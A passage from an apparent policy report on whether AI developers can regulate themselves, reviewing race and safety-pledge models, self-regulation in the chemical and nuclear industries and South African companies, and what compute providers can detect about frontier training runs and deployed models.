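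The result changes when a government can add its own investigations. *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numbers to the model to test it in a laboratory. In the main version, clients pay for investigations, which cost 10 when the organisation conducts them and 40 when the government does. The organisation moves first, and the government then chooses the response that maximises clients' gains.

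| Share of poor results the organisation investigates | Members' payoff with no government | Government's best reply | Members' payoff after that reply | Clients' payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, the organisation investigates 32% of poor results, because this earns its members 17. If a government can also investigate, the same choice earns them only 10, because the government's extra investigations let clients secure honest reports with smaller fees. The organisation then does better to investigate 67% itself, the same rate the government would have chosen as the only investigator, and the government conducts no investigations.

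An observer who counted investigations would see an industry policing itself without help, although the strictness of the policing depends entirely on the government.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play versions of this game in pairs for ten rounds. Fewer than half of the pairs typically made the predicted choices at first, and 50–60% did so in the last few rounds, compared with the 11% expected by chance in the simpler versions. They conclude that the theory's predictions hold, but this is somewhat too strong because up to half of the pairs still departed from them. The errors came mostly from people playing the organisation, who had to anticipate the government's reply. Those playing the government responded correctly more than 90% of the time by the end. A real industry body has lawyers to help it anticipate the government's reply, but a real government may respond less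 reliably than people who have a payoff table.

The threat also has no effect unless the government, acting alone, would investigate more often than the organisation would. A regulator with few staff and poor access to AI models might not meet that condition. Another weakness is that the government in the formal model protects clients, who can leave if they dislike the terms. People harmed by a cyberattack that used an AI model often have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

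*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that the threat of investigations by an industry body can crowd out the penalties that clients would impose through reputation, leaving clients worse off. In AI, a business customer that would otherwise have left a developer after a suspicious incident might stay because an industry auditor had found no breach.

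### Safety pledges between rival developers

AI developers also race one another, which can affect whether they keep their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers competing for a large prize. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. Developers in a larger population gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

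If the prize is large enough, the smaller gains and costs along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The pair therefore does better by being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so when developers copy one another, safety is favoured only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, developers would all do better by being safe but learn to be unsafe.

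Han and colleagues then let developers offer each other a commitment before the race. It binds only if both accept, and either the other developer or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. A developer that refuses to commit faces no punishment, but in the main version committed developers work unsafely against it, so refusing doesn't let it win easily. In simulations, developers that commit and punish cheats come to dominate in the lower part of the range between the two thresholds, while in the upper part developers work safely without committing.

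The private version works best when the punisher loses little by punishing. Han and colleagues compare a case in which the punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to slow the cheater by 1 unit with a case in which both lose 1 unit. In the second case, some developers sign and then cheat. A compute provider might lose less by punishing than a rival developer would, since it can slow a customer by withholding chips and rent those chips to someone else, but only while other customers are waiting.

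The claim that such pledges avoid over-regulation depends on who bears the harm. In this model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but does not harm the public. So when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking, and the pledges leave developers free to take it. If the disaster also harmed outsiders, safety would be the better choice at much lower probabilities, but at those probabilities developers in the model refuse to commit. Han and colleagues also expect legal contracts to secure compliance, so their scheme needs courts even if it needs no AI statute.

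In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race. Each unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Contrary to their preregistered prediction, unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% versions. Players' general appetite for risk also did not predict their choices.

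Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had made one in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need further testing. If they hold, a penalty that falls only on the company taking the risk may be less effective than the models suggest, because companies would be responding more to their rivals than to the penalty. Players could not make pledges or punish each other, so the experiment did not test the remedy that Han and colleagues propose.

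### When rivals can restrain one another

Two models from late 2026 give different results on whether AI developers could agree to slow down without a government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

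Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under a rule that binds every developer, the reduction only has to match the cost of waiting, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. A developer acting alone weighs its gains from speed against only a share of the danger it creates, and it may also lose the commercial prize if it delays. With *N* developers, its threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three developers, the threshold is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. This is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

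In the main scenario, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The best common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut that chance to 6%. If one developer adopts the rule alone, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from the common rule. The starting figure of 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario. When Gan lowers it to 25%, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%.

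Rules that cover only safety work achieve less. In the model, if every developer must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, each responds by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it covers safety controls but not speed. A voluntary pledge on speed would fail too, because each signatory would gain by breaking it.

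That last conclusion depends on assuming that developers choose one level of research for the whole period and can't react if another developer cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can threaten to race for good if the other breaks a shared slow pace. Under some conditions, this threat is enough to keep both firms at that pace without government involvement.

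The conditions depend on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single effective hazard rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is too profitable for any threat to sustain a permanent slow pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is so dangerous that a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these values, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

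If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, track their internal progress. Such a private arrangement could be more useful than a stricter promise, because a promise restrains firms only to the extent that they can detect when it is broken.

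Private sanctions alone can thus sustain safe conduct among developers if there are few of them, a disaster would hurt them badly, and they can detect cheating quickly and punish it at little loss to themselves. Patience and fast progress in safety research also help. Safe conduct is harder to sustain when the prize for coming first is large and, usually, when there are more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. They also show that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

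Another possible sanction is exclusion from something valuable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for developers to share computing power and data, and charges a fee to cover the added risk of catastrophe. Developers deal honestly because those who cheat would lose access to later deals. But this works only if sharing is worth much more than the fee and developers can't easily arrange it directly. The largest developers may also need sharing least, since they have the most computing power of their own.

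*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies in a development chain and finds that a low legal minimum for safety can leave a product less safe than no minimum. A higher minimum can leave both companies better off, because each knows that the other must meet it. Regulating only one company does not achieve the full gain. Developers may therefore want a law out of self-interest, a possibility that models leave out if they assume firms only try to avoid regulation.

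### Concealment, foreign rivals and irreversible harm

Most of these models assume that cheating is easier to catch than it is likely to be in practice. Investigators in the fraud model always discover the truth, and the developers that pledge safety can see when a partner has worked unsafely. Fudenberg and Koh allow concealment only for a fixed period, after which everything becomes known. A developer that keeps its best AI model for internal use might never reach that point.

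The regulator's motives for punishing also need explaining. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models users, developers and regulators as separate players, and its regulators need an incentive to do their job, such as funding that rises with AI use. A regulator funded this way would have some reason to avoid rules that slow adoption.

Foreign competition also complicates agreements among companies in one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that developers must keep devoting at least about 0.85% of their computing power to capability research to preserve a national lead. Gan's best common rule, which leaves out foreign rivals, allows only 0.06%. If the two calculations are comparable, an industry that followed the safest rule for its members would fall behind foreign rivals, and its own government might press it to abandon the rule. Agreements between countries also get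 harder to police as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a secret advance would take less and less time.

Some omissions make the models too pessimistic. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most of them assume a single winner, although several AI products could coexist and developers could share safety tests. A smaller prize for coming first would make restraint easier to sustain in both Gan's and Han's models.

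Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for both private sanctions and the threat of law, since both usually work by penalizing a company afterward. Suppose a $10 million test would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy a company worth $500 million and cost everyone else $100 billion. The test would save the public an expected $1 billion but the company only $5 million, so the company skips it. The threat of a later fine, expulsion or statute can't change that decision, because the disaster would already have destroyed the company. Someone would have to require the test before the model runs, which either a compute provider or a legislature could do.

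## Evidence from other industries

Older industries have written their own rules for decades, long enough for researchers to check whether companies followed them. The most useful studies cover European recycling agreements, American chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and employers in South Africa during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. They show how companies behave when following a private rule is expensive.

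### What keeps an agreement going

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared two European recycling agreements, one by makers of PVC, a plastic used in pipes and window frames, and one by the paper industry. Both industries agreed to regulate themselves because they faced the threat of legislation, even though the European Commission did not officially recognise their standards.

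Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, so the paper industry had a strong commercial reason to keep its promise, and its agreement worked without government monitoring. PVC makers had less to gain from recycling and needed continuing pressure. Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude from the comparison that carrying out such an agreement requires at least a weak threat of government intervention and that monitoring by campaign groups is not enough, although this conclusion fits the PVC agreement better than the paper one.

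Because both industries faced the threat of a law, comparing them can't show whether either would have acted without that threat. The comparison is better evidence of what sustains an agreement, although the two industries differ in many ways besides the value of their waste.

A credible threat does not always produce a private rule either. Meyer studied European intermodal transport, in which freight travels by ship, rail and road in the same container. The industry believed the Commission's threat to legislate, and European institutions had fairly strong control over the private rule-making, but the threat still did not have the effect the theory predicts.

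Some AI safeguards, like paper recycling, pay for themselves. A developer will keep trying to stop its model from inventing facts, for example, because customers value accuracy. But few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, so a promise to maintain that refusal is more like the PVC agreement once the threat of law has passed.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

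In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A company with a good record could therefore do little by itself to regain trust.

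The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they covered companies' procedures rather than their results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and let each company choose its own target.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often restricts the penalties that companies can impose on one another.

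*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked despite having no sanctions. One theory was that members would improve faster than other companies because they would shame laggards, absorb new values and share good methods. The opposing theory was that companies would join to improve their reputation and then make less effort.

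King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

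Larger, better-known and more specialised chemical companies were more likely to join the programme, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, which made an effect hard to detect. The result is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed improvement down.

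After 1990 the average non-member cut its toxic emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the average member sped up by only about 2 points, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The association could have presented this as a success, even though its members were not improving faster than non-members.

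Membership may have been what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If every company in a programme displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which of them is worst. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted practice.

These findings have limits. The main model explains less than 10% of the variation in companies' improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members and so looked dirtier at the start. The codes also cover more than toxic releases, and members may have done better in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies.

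Later researchers tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join voluntary programmes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, did so statistically with data on 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study with King and Lenox's as finding such programmes counterproductive at worst, and note that other researchers consider them quite effective.

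Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical industry defended Responsible Care by saying it had already replaced the old codes and that a United Nations summit had praised the programme. In 2005 the programme required every member to obtain independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later observed, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation.

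The early version of Responsible Care closely resembles the safety frameworks that AI developers first published voluntarily. A developer that chooses its own risk thresholds, assesses itself against them and faces no penalty from its peers is in much the same position as a chemical company in 1990. Outsiders may likewise learn little about a developer's safety from its decision to join an AI safety pledge.

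Testing this for AI would be difficult. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a statute required both to publish their emissions in the same form. AI has no equivalent public record. The incident reports that California now requires are a start, but incident counts are hard to compare when one developer has far more users than another.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

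American nuclear companies built a much stricter private system after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how safety changed afterwards, Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation surprisingly successful. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could ruin every company's business.

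INPO's inspection teams include staff from other nuclear companies and measure a plant against a standard of excellence higher than the legal minimum. Inspection reports are confidential, but once a year the companies' chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking of the plants, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can escalate a poor performer's problems to the company's board. Its pressure can force executives out or lead to a shutdown, and its ratings affect a company's insurance premiums. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority, so the companies were willing to strengthen INPO even though it was already causing them trouble.

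Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the public regulator, argues that nuclear companies created INPO because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, had in effect made them one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. This is one writer's interpretation, but it suggests that a government can encourage private policing by making companies share the cost of accidents, without telling them how to run their plants.

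INPO also had the backing of a public regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies and act as an outside auditor. INPO has twice shown the NRC an assessment INPO had made of a plant, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. This fits the formal models in which an industry body strictly polices its members because a government could take over.

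But the regulator may have been less of a threat than this suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had in effect left the industry to regulate itself. If he was right, INPO may have worked well with little help from the state. The NRC may also have relaxed its oversight because INPO existed. In that case, private rules partly replaced public ones, but this wouldn't show that they could replace them entirely.

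The evidence can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's, because INPO inspected every American plant, leaving no uninspected plants for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island. Rees's detailed history explains how peer pressure worked, but it can't isolate INPO's effect as a statistical comparison might. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, also credit INPO with part of the nuclear industry's relative success, but they warn that some of its methods can't or shouldn't be moved to another industry.

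Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed what made nuclear power unusual: a single accident had transformed the industry, companies served separate regions and competed little, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect from one another.

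### South African companies and HIV/AIDS

South Africa provides the strongest case for private action without a threat from the local state. By 2004 more than 10% of the population was believed to have HIV. *Governing HIV/AIDS in South Africa* (Mueller-Debus, Thauer and Börzel, 2009) describes a government that lacked money, staff and, in part, the will to respond. Its plan for 2000 to 2005 contained no explicit commitment to treatment. The government decided in 2003 to provide antiretroviral drugs on a large scale, but coverage was only 23% in 2005. Senior politicians, including the president and the health minister, denied a link between HIV and AIDS.

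Companies had no reason to fear that this government would force them to provide medical treatment for their workers. Car makers still set up workplace programmes, and large mining companies ran programmes for both employees and nearby communities. *Does it Really Take the State?* (Börzel, Hönke and Thauer, 2012) explains the car makers' programmes mainly by cost. They had invested in their employees' skills and lost that investment when employees became too ill to work or left to care for relatives.

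This explanation fits mining companies less well because their workforce was mostly low-skilled. They responded to public pressure and to the cost of sick employees, which South Africa's strong labour law raised, so the state had some influence even here.

As part of a four-year research project, Mueller-Debus and colleagues compared 14 cases, drawing on 66 interviews with companies, retailers, unions, officials, campaign groups and other experts. This method is good for uncovering motives, though managers may describe their own generously. It is much less useful for estimating how many infections the programmes prevented. In their conclusion to a book on the project, Börzel, Thauer and Hönke also report ample evidence of voluntary action, but with significant variation.

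A company could treat its own employees, but it could not build the clinics needed to reach their families and neighbours. Börzel and colleagues call this a "coupled" task because success depends on several organisations doing their part, and they expect such tasks to need the state. The government's opposition to mainstream science also obstructed companies that wanted to act.

*Between Cause and Cure* (Hönke, 2013) argues that mining companies had contributed significantly to the spread of HIV through the migrant labour system they had used for 120 years. People may not trust help from a company they blame for the problem, and *Multinational Corporations and Service Provision in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Hönke and Thauer, 2014) argues that company services must be legitimate, as well as properly designed, to be effective.

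The project also examined environmental rules. Börzel and colleagues compared three car makers that were alike in most important respects, except that two sold to wealthier buyers and one to the mass market, so the comparison isolates the effect of brand reputation fairly well. All three had certified environmental and quality management systems and required them from their direct suppliers. The two premium brands also had internal environmental rules that went beyond European law, while the mass producer's internal rules focused on quality. Reputation therefore appears to have raised an already high standard. But global headquarters set the stricter rules, so foreign law may have influenced them too.

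South Africa's car makers later persuaded the government to tighten emission limits, partly to keep out cheaper Chinese and Indian cars. The limits may have improved air quality, but they didn't help people in remote townships who needed an affordable car to reach work. Large AI developers could similarly turn their private safety practices into a legal requirement that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, and that law might serve the developers more than the public.

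Coupled tasks are also a problem in AI. A developer can close a criminal's account on its own, but protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks also requires the help of software makers, hospital staff and the police.

Even a weak state could sometimes credibly threaten one company. Börzel and colleagues describe how campaigners can press officials to concentrate their few resources on a single target, putting its permission to operate at risk. The EU's small enforcement team could likewise focus on one AI provider, though this threatens a famous developer more than an obscure one.

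### How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

Private rules worked best in these industries when a small number of companies shared a reputation and gained something from complying, outsiders or peers could see the harm, and someone could punish companies that fell behind. Nuclear power met nearly all of these conditions, while Responsible Care met only some.

The comparison with AI is useful because AI developers face the same temptation to free-ride. But the older industries had fixed plants that inspectors could visit, whereas AI models can be easily copied. They were also already subject to laws on pollution, liability and employment. Private rules that failed even with these advantages will probably fail in AI too, and those that succeeded may not work without them.

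Frontier AI comes closest to nuclear power in the number of companies. INPO has 27 members, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and only a handful of developers train the most capable models. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear ones do. But an American utility could close a reactor for repairs without worrying that a foreign one would take its customers, whereas an AI developer that delays a model has to worry about losing customers to foreign competitors. Companies just behind the frontier can also publish weights that anyone may use.

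Shared reputation is weaker in AI than in chemicals. People near a chemical works may not know who owns it, but users of a chatbot usually know which company made it. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, some users will switch to a competitor, which gains from the incident. A disaster that turned voters against all advanced AI would hurt every developer, so peer pressure should be strongest for the most extreme risks.

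Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, and the nuclear power industry created INPO after the Three Mile Island accident. If AI developers also wait for an accident before giving a private body real authority, it will be too late for that body to prevent the accident.

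AI harms vary more in visibility than the harms in any of the older cases. Victims of a sexual deepfake can often show what happened to them, but a developer may be the only one that knows its unreleased model helped a tester with a dangerous experiment, or that staff skipped a safety test before using the model internally. Peer inspection would help, but INPO's method depends on companies opening their plants to staff from other companies. AI developers would be reluctant to show rivals their training methods, so they would probably need independent inspectors with technical skill and strict duties of confidentiality.

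Companies can profit from adopting some AI safeguards, as they did from recycling paper and treating skilled car workers, but much less from safeguards that mainly protect strangers. Those would have to be enforced by others in the AI supply chain. Large business customers could demand certificates, as South African car makers did of their suppliers, and compute providers could refuse service to developers that don't comply. But compute providers have a weaker incentive to enforce safeguards than car makers, which want good parts, because careless developers are paying customers too.

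The European Commission is the public body whose role is closest to the NRC's, because it can restrict a model's access to the EU market. In the United States, an AI version of INPO could report a reckless member to a state attorney general, who could sue for a penalty. For a large developer, that penalty would be a much smaller threat than the NRC's power to close a reactor.

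## What compute providers can see, demand and refuse

A compute provider can switch off the chips an AI developer rents, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a nuclear plant. It also knows how many chips the developer uses and for how long, which outsiders rarely know. Formal models suggest that rival developers can restrain one another only if they detect cheating quickly, and a provider that hosts training runs is well placed to detect it. It is less clear whether the provider would look for cheating or act on what it found.

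### Four jobs for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Banks have a similar role in finance, where they check who their customers are, keep records and can block suspicious transfers. Compute providers would secure AI models against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers say about their work, and refuse service to those that break the rules.

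Heim and colleagues propose legal duties for compute providers that would complement the regulation of developers, not replace it. But they add that a provider could write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. The provider's technical capabilities are the same in either case.

Providers already do some of these jobs. They keep detailed records for accurate billing and routinely close accounts. They also guard their buildings, run firewalls and update their hardware, which is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too. Heim and colleagues think these measures would almost certainly fail against government hackers, who are the most likely to want a frontier model.

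A compute provider can cut off a whole customer, but to stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, it would need to see the customer's code or data. Cutting off a large developer could also take down every product that relies on its models, so a provider might hesitate to do it over a missed safety test. It has milder options, such as slowing a job down or withholding extra chips until the developer provides the missing evidence.

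### What the machines reveal

Verification is the hardest job, because providers know a lot about how much computing a customer does and very little about its purpose.

| Information | What a provider can learn | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | By faking much of it |
| Number of chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult or impossible |
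| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | By changing the job, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity inside each chip | How much computing the customer actually did | By changing the job, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, data and model settings | What the model is learning and whether the developer tested it | No need, since providers don't normally inspect it |

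In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would occupy tens of thousands of linked chips, keep them almost constantly busy, produce regular traffic patterns between them and exchange little data with the internet. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that companies often already collect such information to improve their services.

Software can also sort jobs automatically. In one line of research, programs trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the programs. Even with a 5% error rate, a provider screening 10,000 ordinary jobs would wrongly report 500 of them to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest looking first at the few customers with enough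 chips to train a frontier model, asking them what they are doing, and using the software to check their answers.

Privacy limits what providers can do. Their terms generally forbid staff to look at customers' data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the machines working or to comply with the law. Without that promise, a developer would be unlikely to put its most valuable model on another company's servers. Privacy law is less of an obstacle to monitoring frontier training than to most other monitoring, because the customers are companies and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

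A provider can tell that a customer has probably trained a very large model, but not whether the customer tested it for its ability to help make a biological weapon, which is closer to what a safety rule needs to establish. Heim and colleagues hope "confidential computing" will eventually close this gap. It uses a sealed-off area of a chip that can issue a signed statement (an attestation) about the code it ran without revealing the code. A developer could then prove to its provider that it had run a particular test without showing anything else.

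### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 8.4 million seconds,

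or about 97 days. A single provider could hardly miss it, because the bill alone would show 30,000 linked chips in use for more than three months. Heim and colleagues give a larger example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but by this formula their cluster would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

If the developer splits the run equally over five providers, each supplies only 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The developer could use the providers one after another, renting 30,000 chips from each for about 19 days. The size of the cluster would raise concern even though each provider's total would look harmless, so Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the amount.

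Using all five providers at once hides the run better, because each sees only 6,000 chips. The remaining clue is the data that the five clusters must exchange during training, which providers meter and sometimes charge for. *Beyond Training* warns that newer training methods exchange much less data, so this clue may disappear too.

The five providers could find the run by pooling their records. But competition law may restrict what customer information rivals can exchange, and a developer would not want its plans shared across the industry. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system for matching records without disclosing them. They also expect splitting a run among providers to become impractical for the very largest models. If each new generation needs ten times as much computing as the last, a threshold just above today's models would force an evader to find more than ten providers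 with enough spare chips.

This is more reassuring about developers that want to lead the field than about those that want to catch up. According to *Beyond Training*, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could train an equally capable one with about 1.1 × 10^25, using a single provider and without coming near the threshold.

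Newer chips also reduce the number a developer needs. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision. With 30,000 of them, the run would take 43 days instead of 97. Finishing in 97 days would take only about 13,000 B200s, or 2,600 at each of five providers. Nvidia has since begun selling the more advanced Vera Rubin, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A provider that still looked for customers with tens of thousands of chips would miss a run split among several providers, so its checks have to count operations instead.

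### Controls on models already in use

Compute providers also run finished models for customers, and Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists twenty controls that they and other companies could apply at that stage. Six monitor a model's behavior, seven verify information about that behavior, and seven restrict the model. Ansari rated how ready each control is, using documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026.

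Fifteen of the controls were ready to deploy, including metering each request, identifying account holders, filtering a model's answers and cutting off access. "Ready" means only that a major company already uses the underlying technology, which is a lenient standard. Companies built most of these tools to bill customers and prevent abuse, and an outsider may have no way to check that they work.

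Ansari then judged how useful each control would be under four arrangements that differ in who holds authority. A control could be a main lever, a supporting measure, not currently useful, or blocked because the arrangement lacks something the control needs.

| Who holds authority | Main lever | Supporting | No use at present | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national regulator | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
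| Several governments acting together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Six of the national regulator's seven levers become supporting measures under self-regulation. The technology is identical, but an industry body can impose a measure such as output filters only on its members, while a regulator can impose it on every company in its territory. The seventh lever, restricting the countries in which a model runs, has no use under self-regulation because companies can't draw or enforce legal borders.

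Cloud platforms have the most controls available to them, and they are private companies. They can meter, filter or stop any request that passes through their systems, even if the model's developer objects. This is the best support in *Beyond Training* for the idea that private rules could do a regulator's work. But the paper's ratings measure whether a platform could use a control, and are weak evidence of whether it would use one against a profitable customer.

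The ratings are also one person's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven controls and agreed exactly on five, but nobody did the same for the four arrangements. Ansari searched the companies' documents for key terms and did not read them in full.

Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against an ordinary user trying to misuse a model, but none is adequate against a government-level organisation that runs models on its own servers.

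### Who can vouch for an attestation

Self-regulation blocks three controls, all of them forms of attestation: a signed statement from a sealed-off area of a chip, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, and a hardware-backed certificate attached to each answer.

The argument for an independent authority is that a signed statement convinces an outsider only if the outsider trusts whoever vouches for the signature and for the software that was running. Under self-regulation, the companies that make the statements also write the standards for judging them. If a developer signed a statement that it had passed a safety test, its customers would still rely on the developer and its peers to define "passed". Governments acting together could create an authority that they all recognise, so *Beyond Training* rates chip attestation as a main lever for them.

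Part of this conclusion follows from how Ansari defines self-regulation, and he acknowledges that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the ratings. His table also weakens the case that the authority must be public, since it rates chip attestation as a supporting measure for cloud platforms as well as for a national regulator. Independence from the company under scrutiny seems to be what matters, and a private body could have it. A cloud company lacks that independence when it attests to its own model or to the model of a developer it has invested in.

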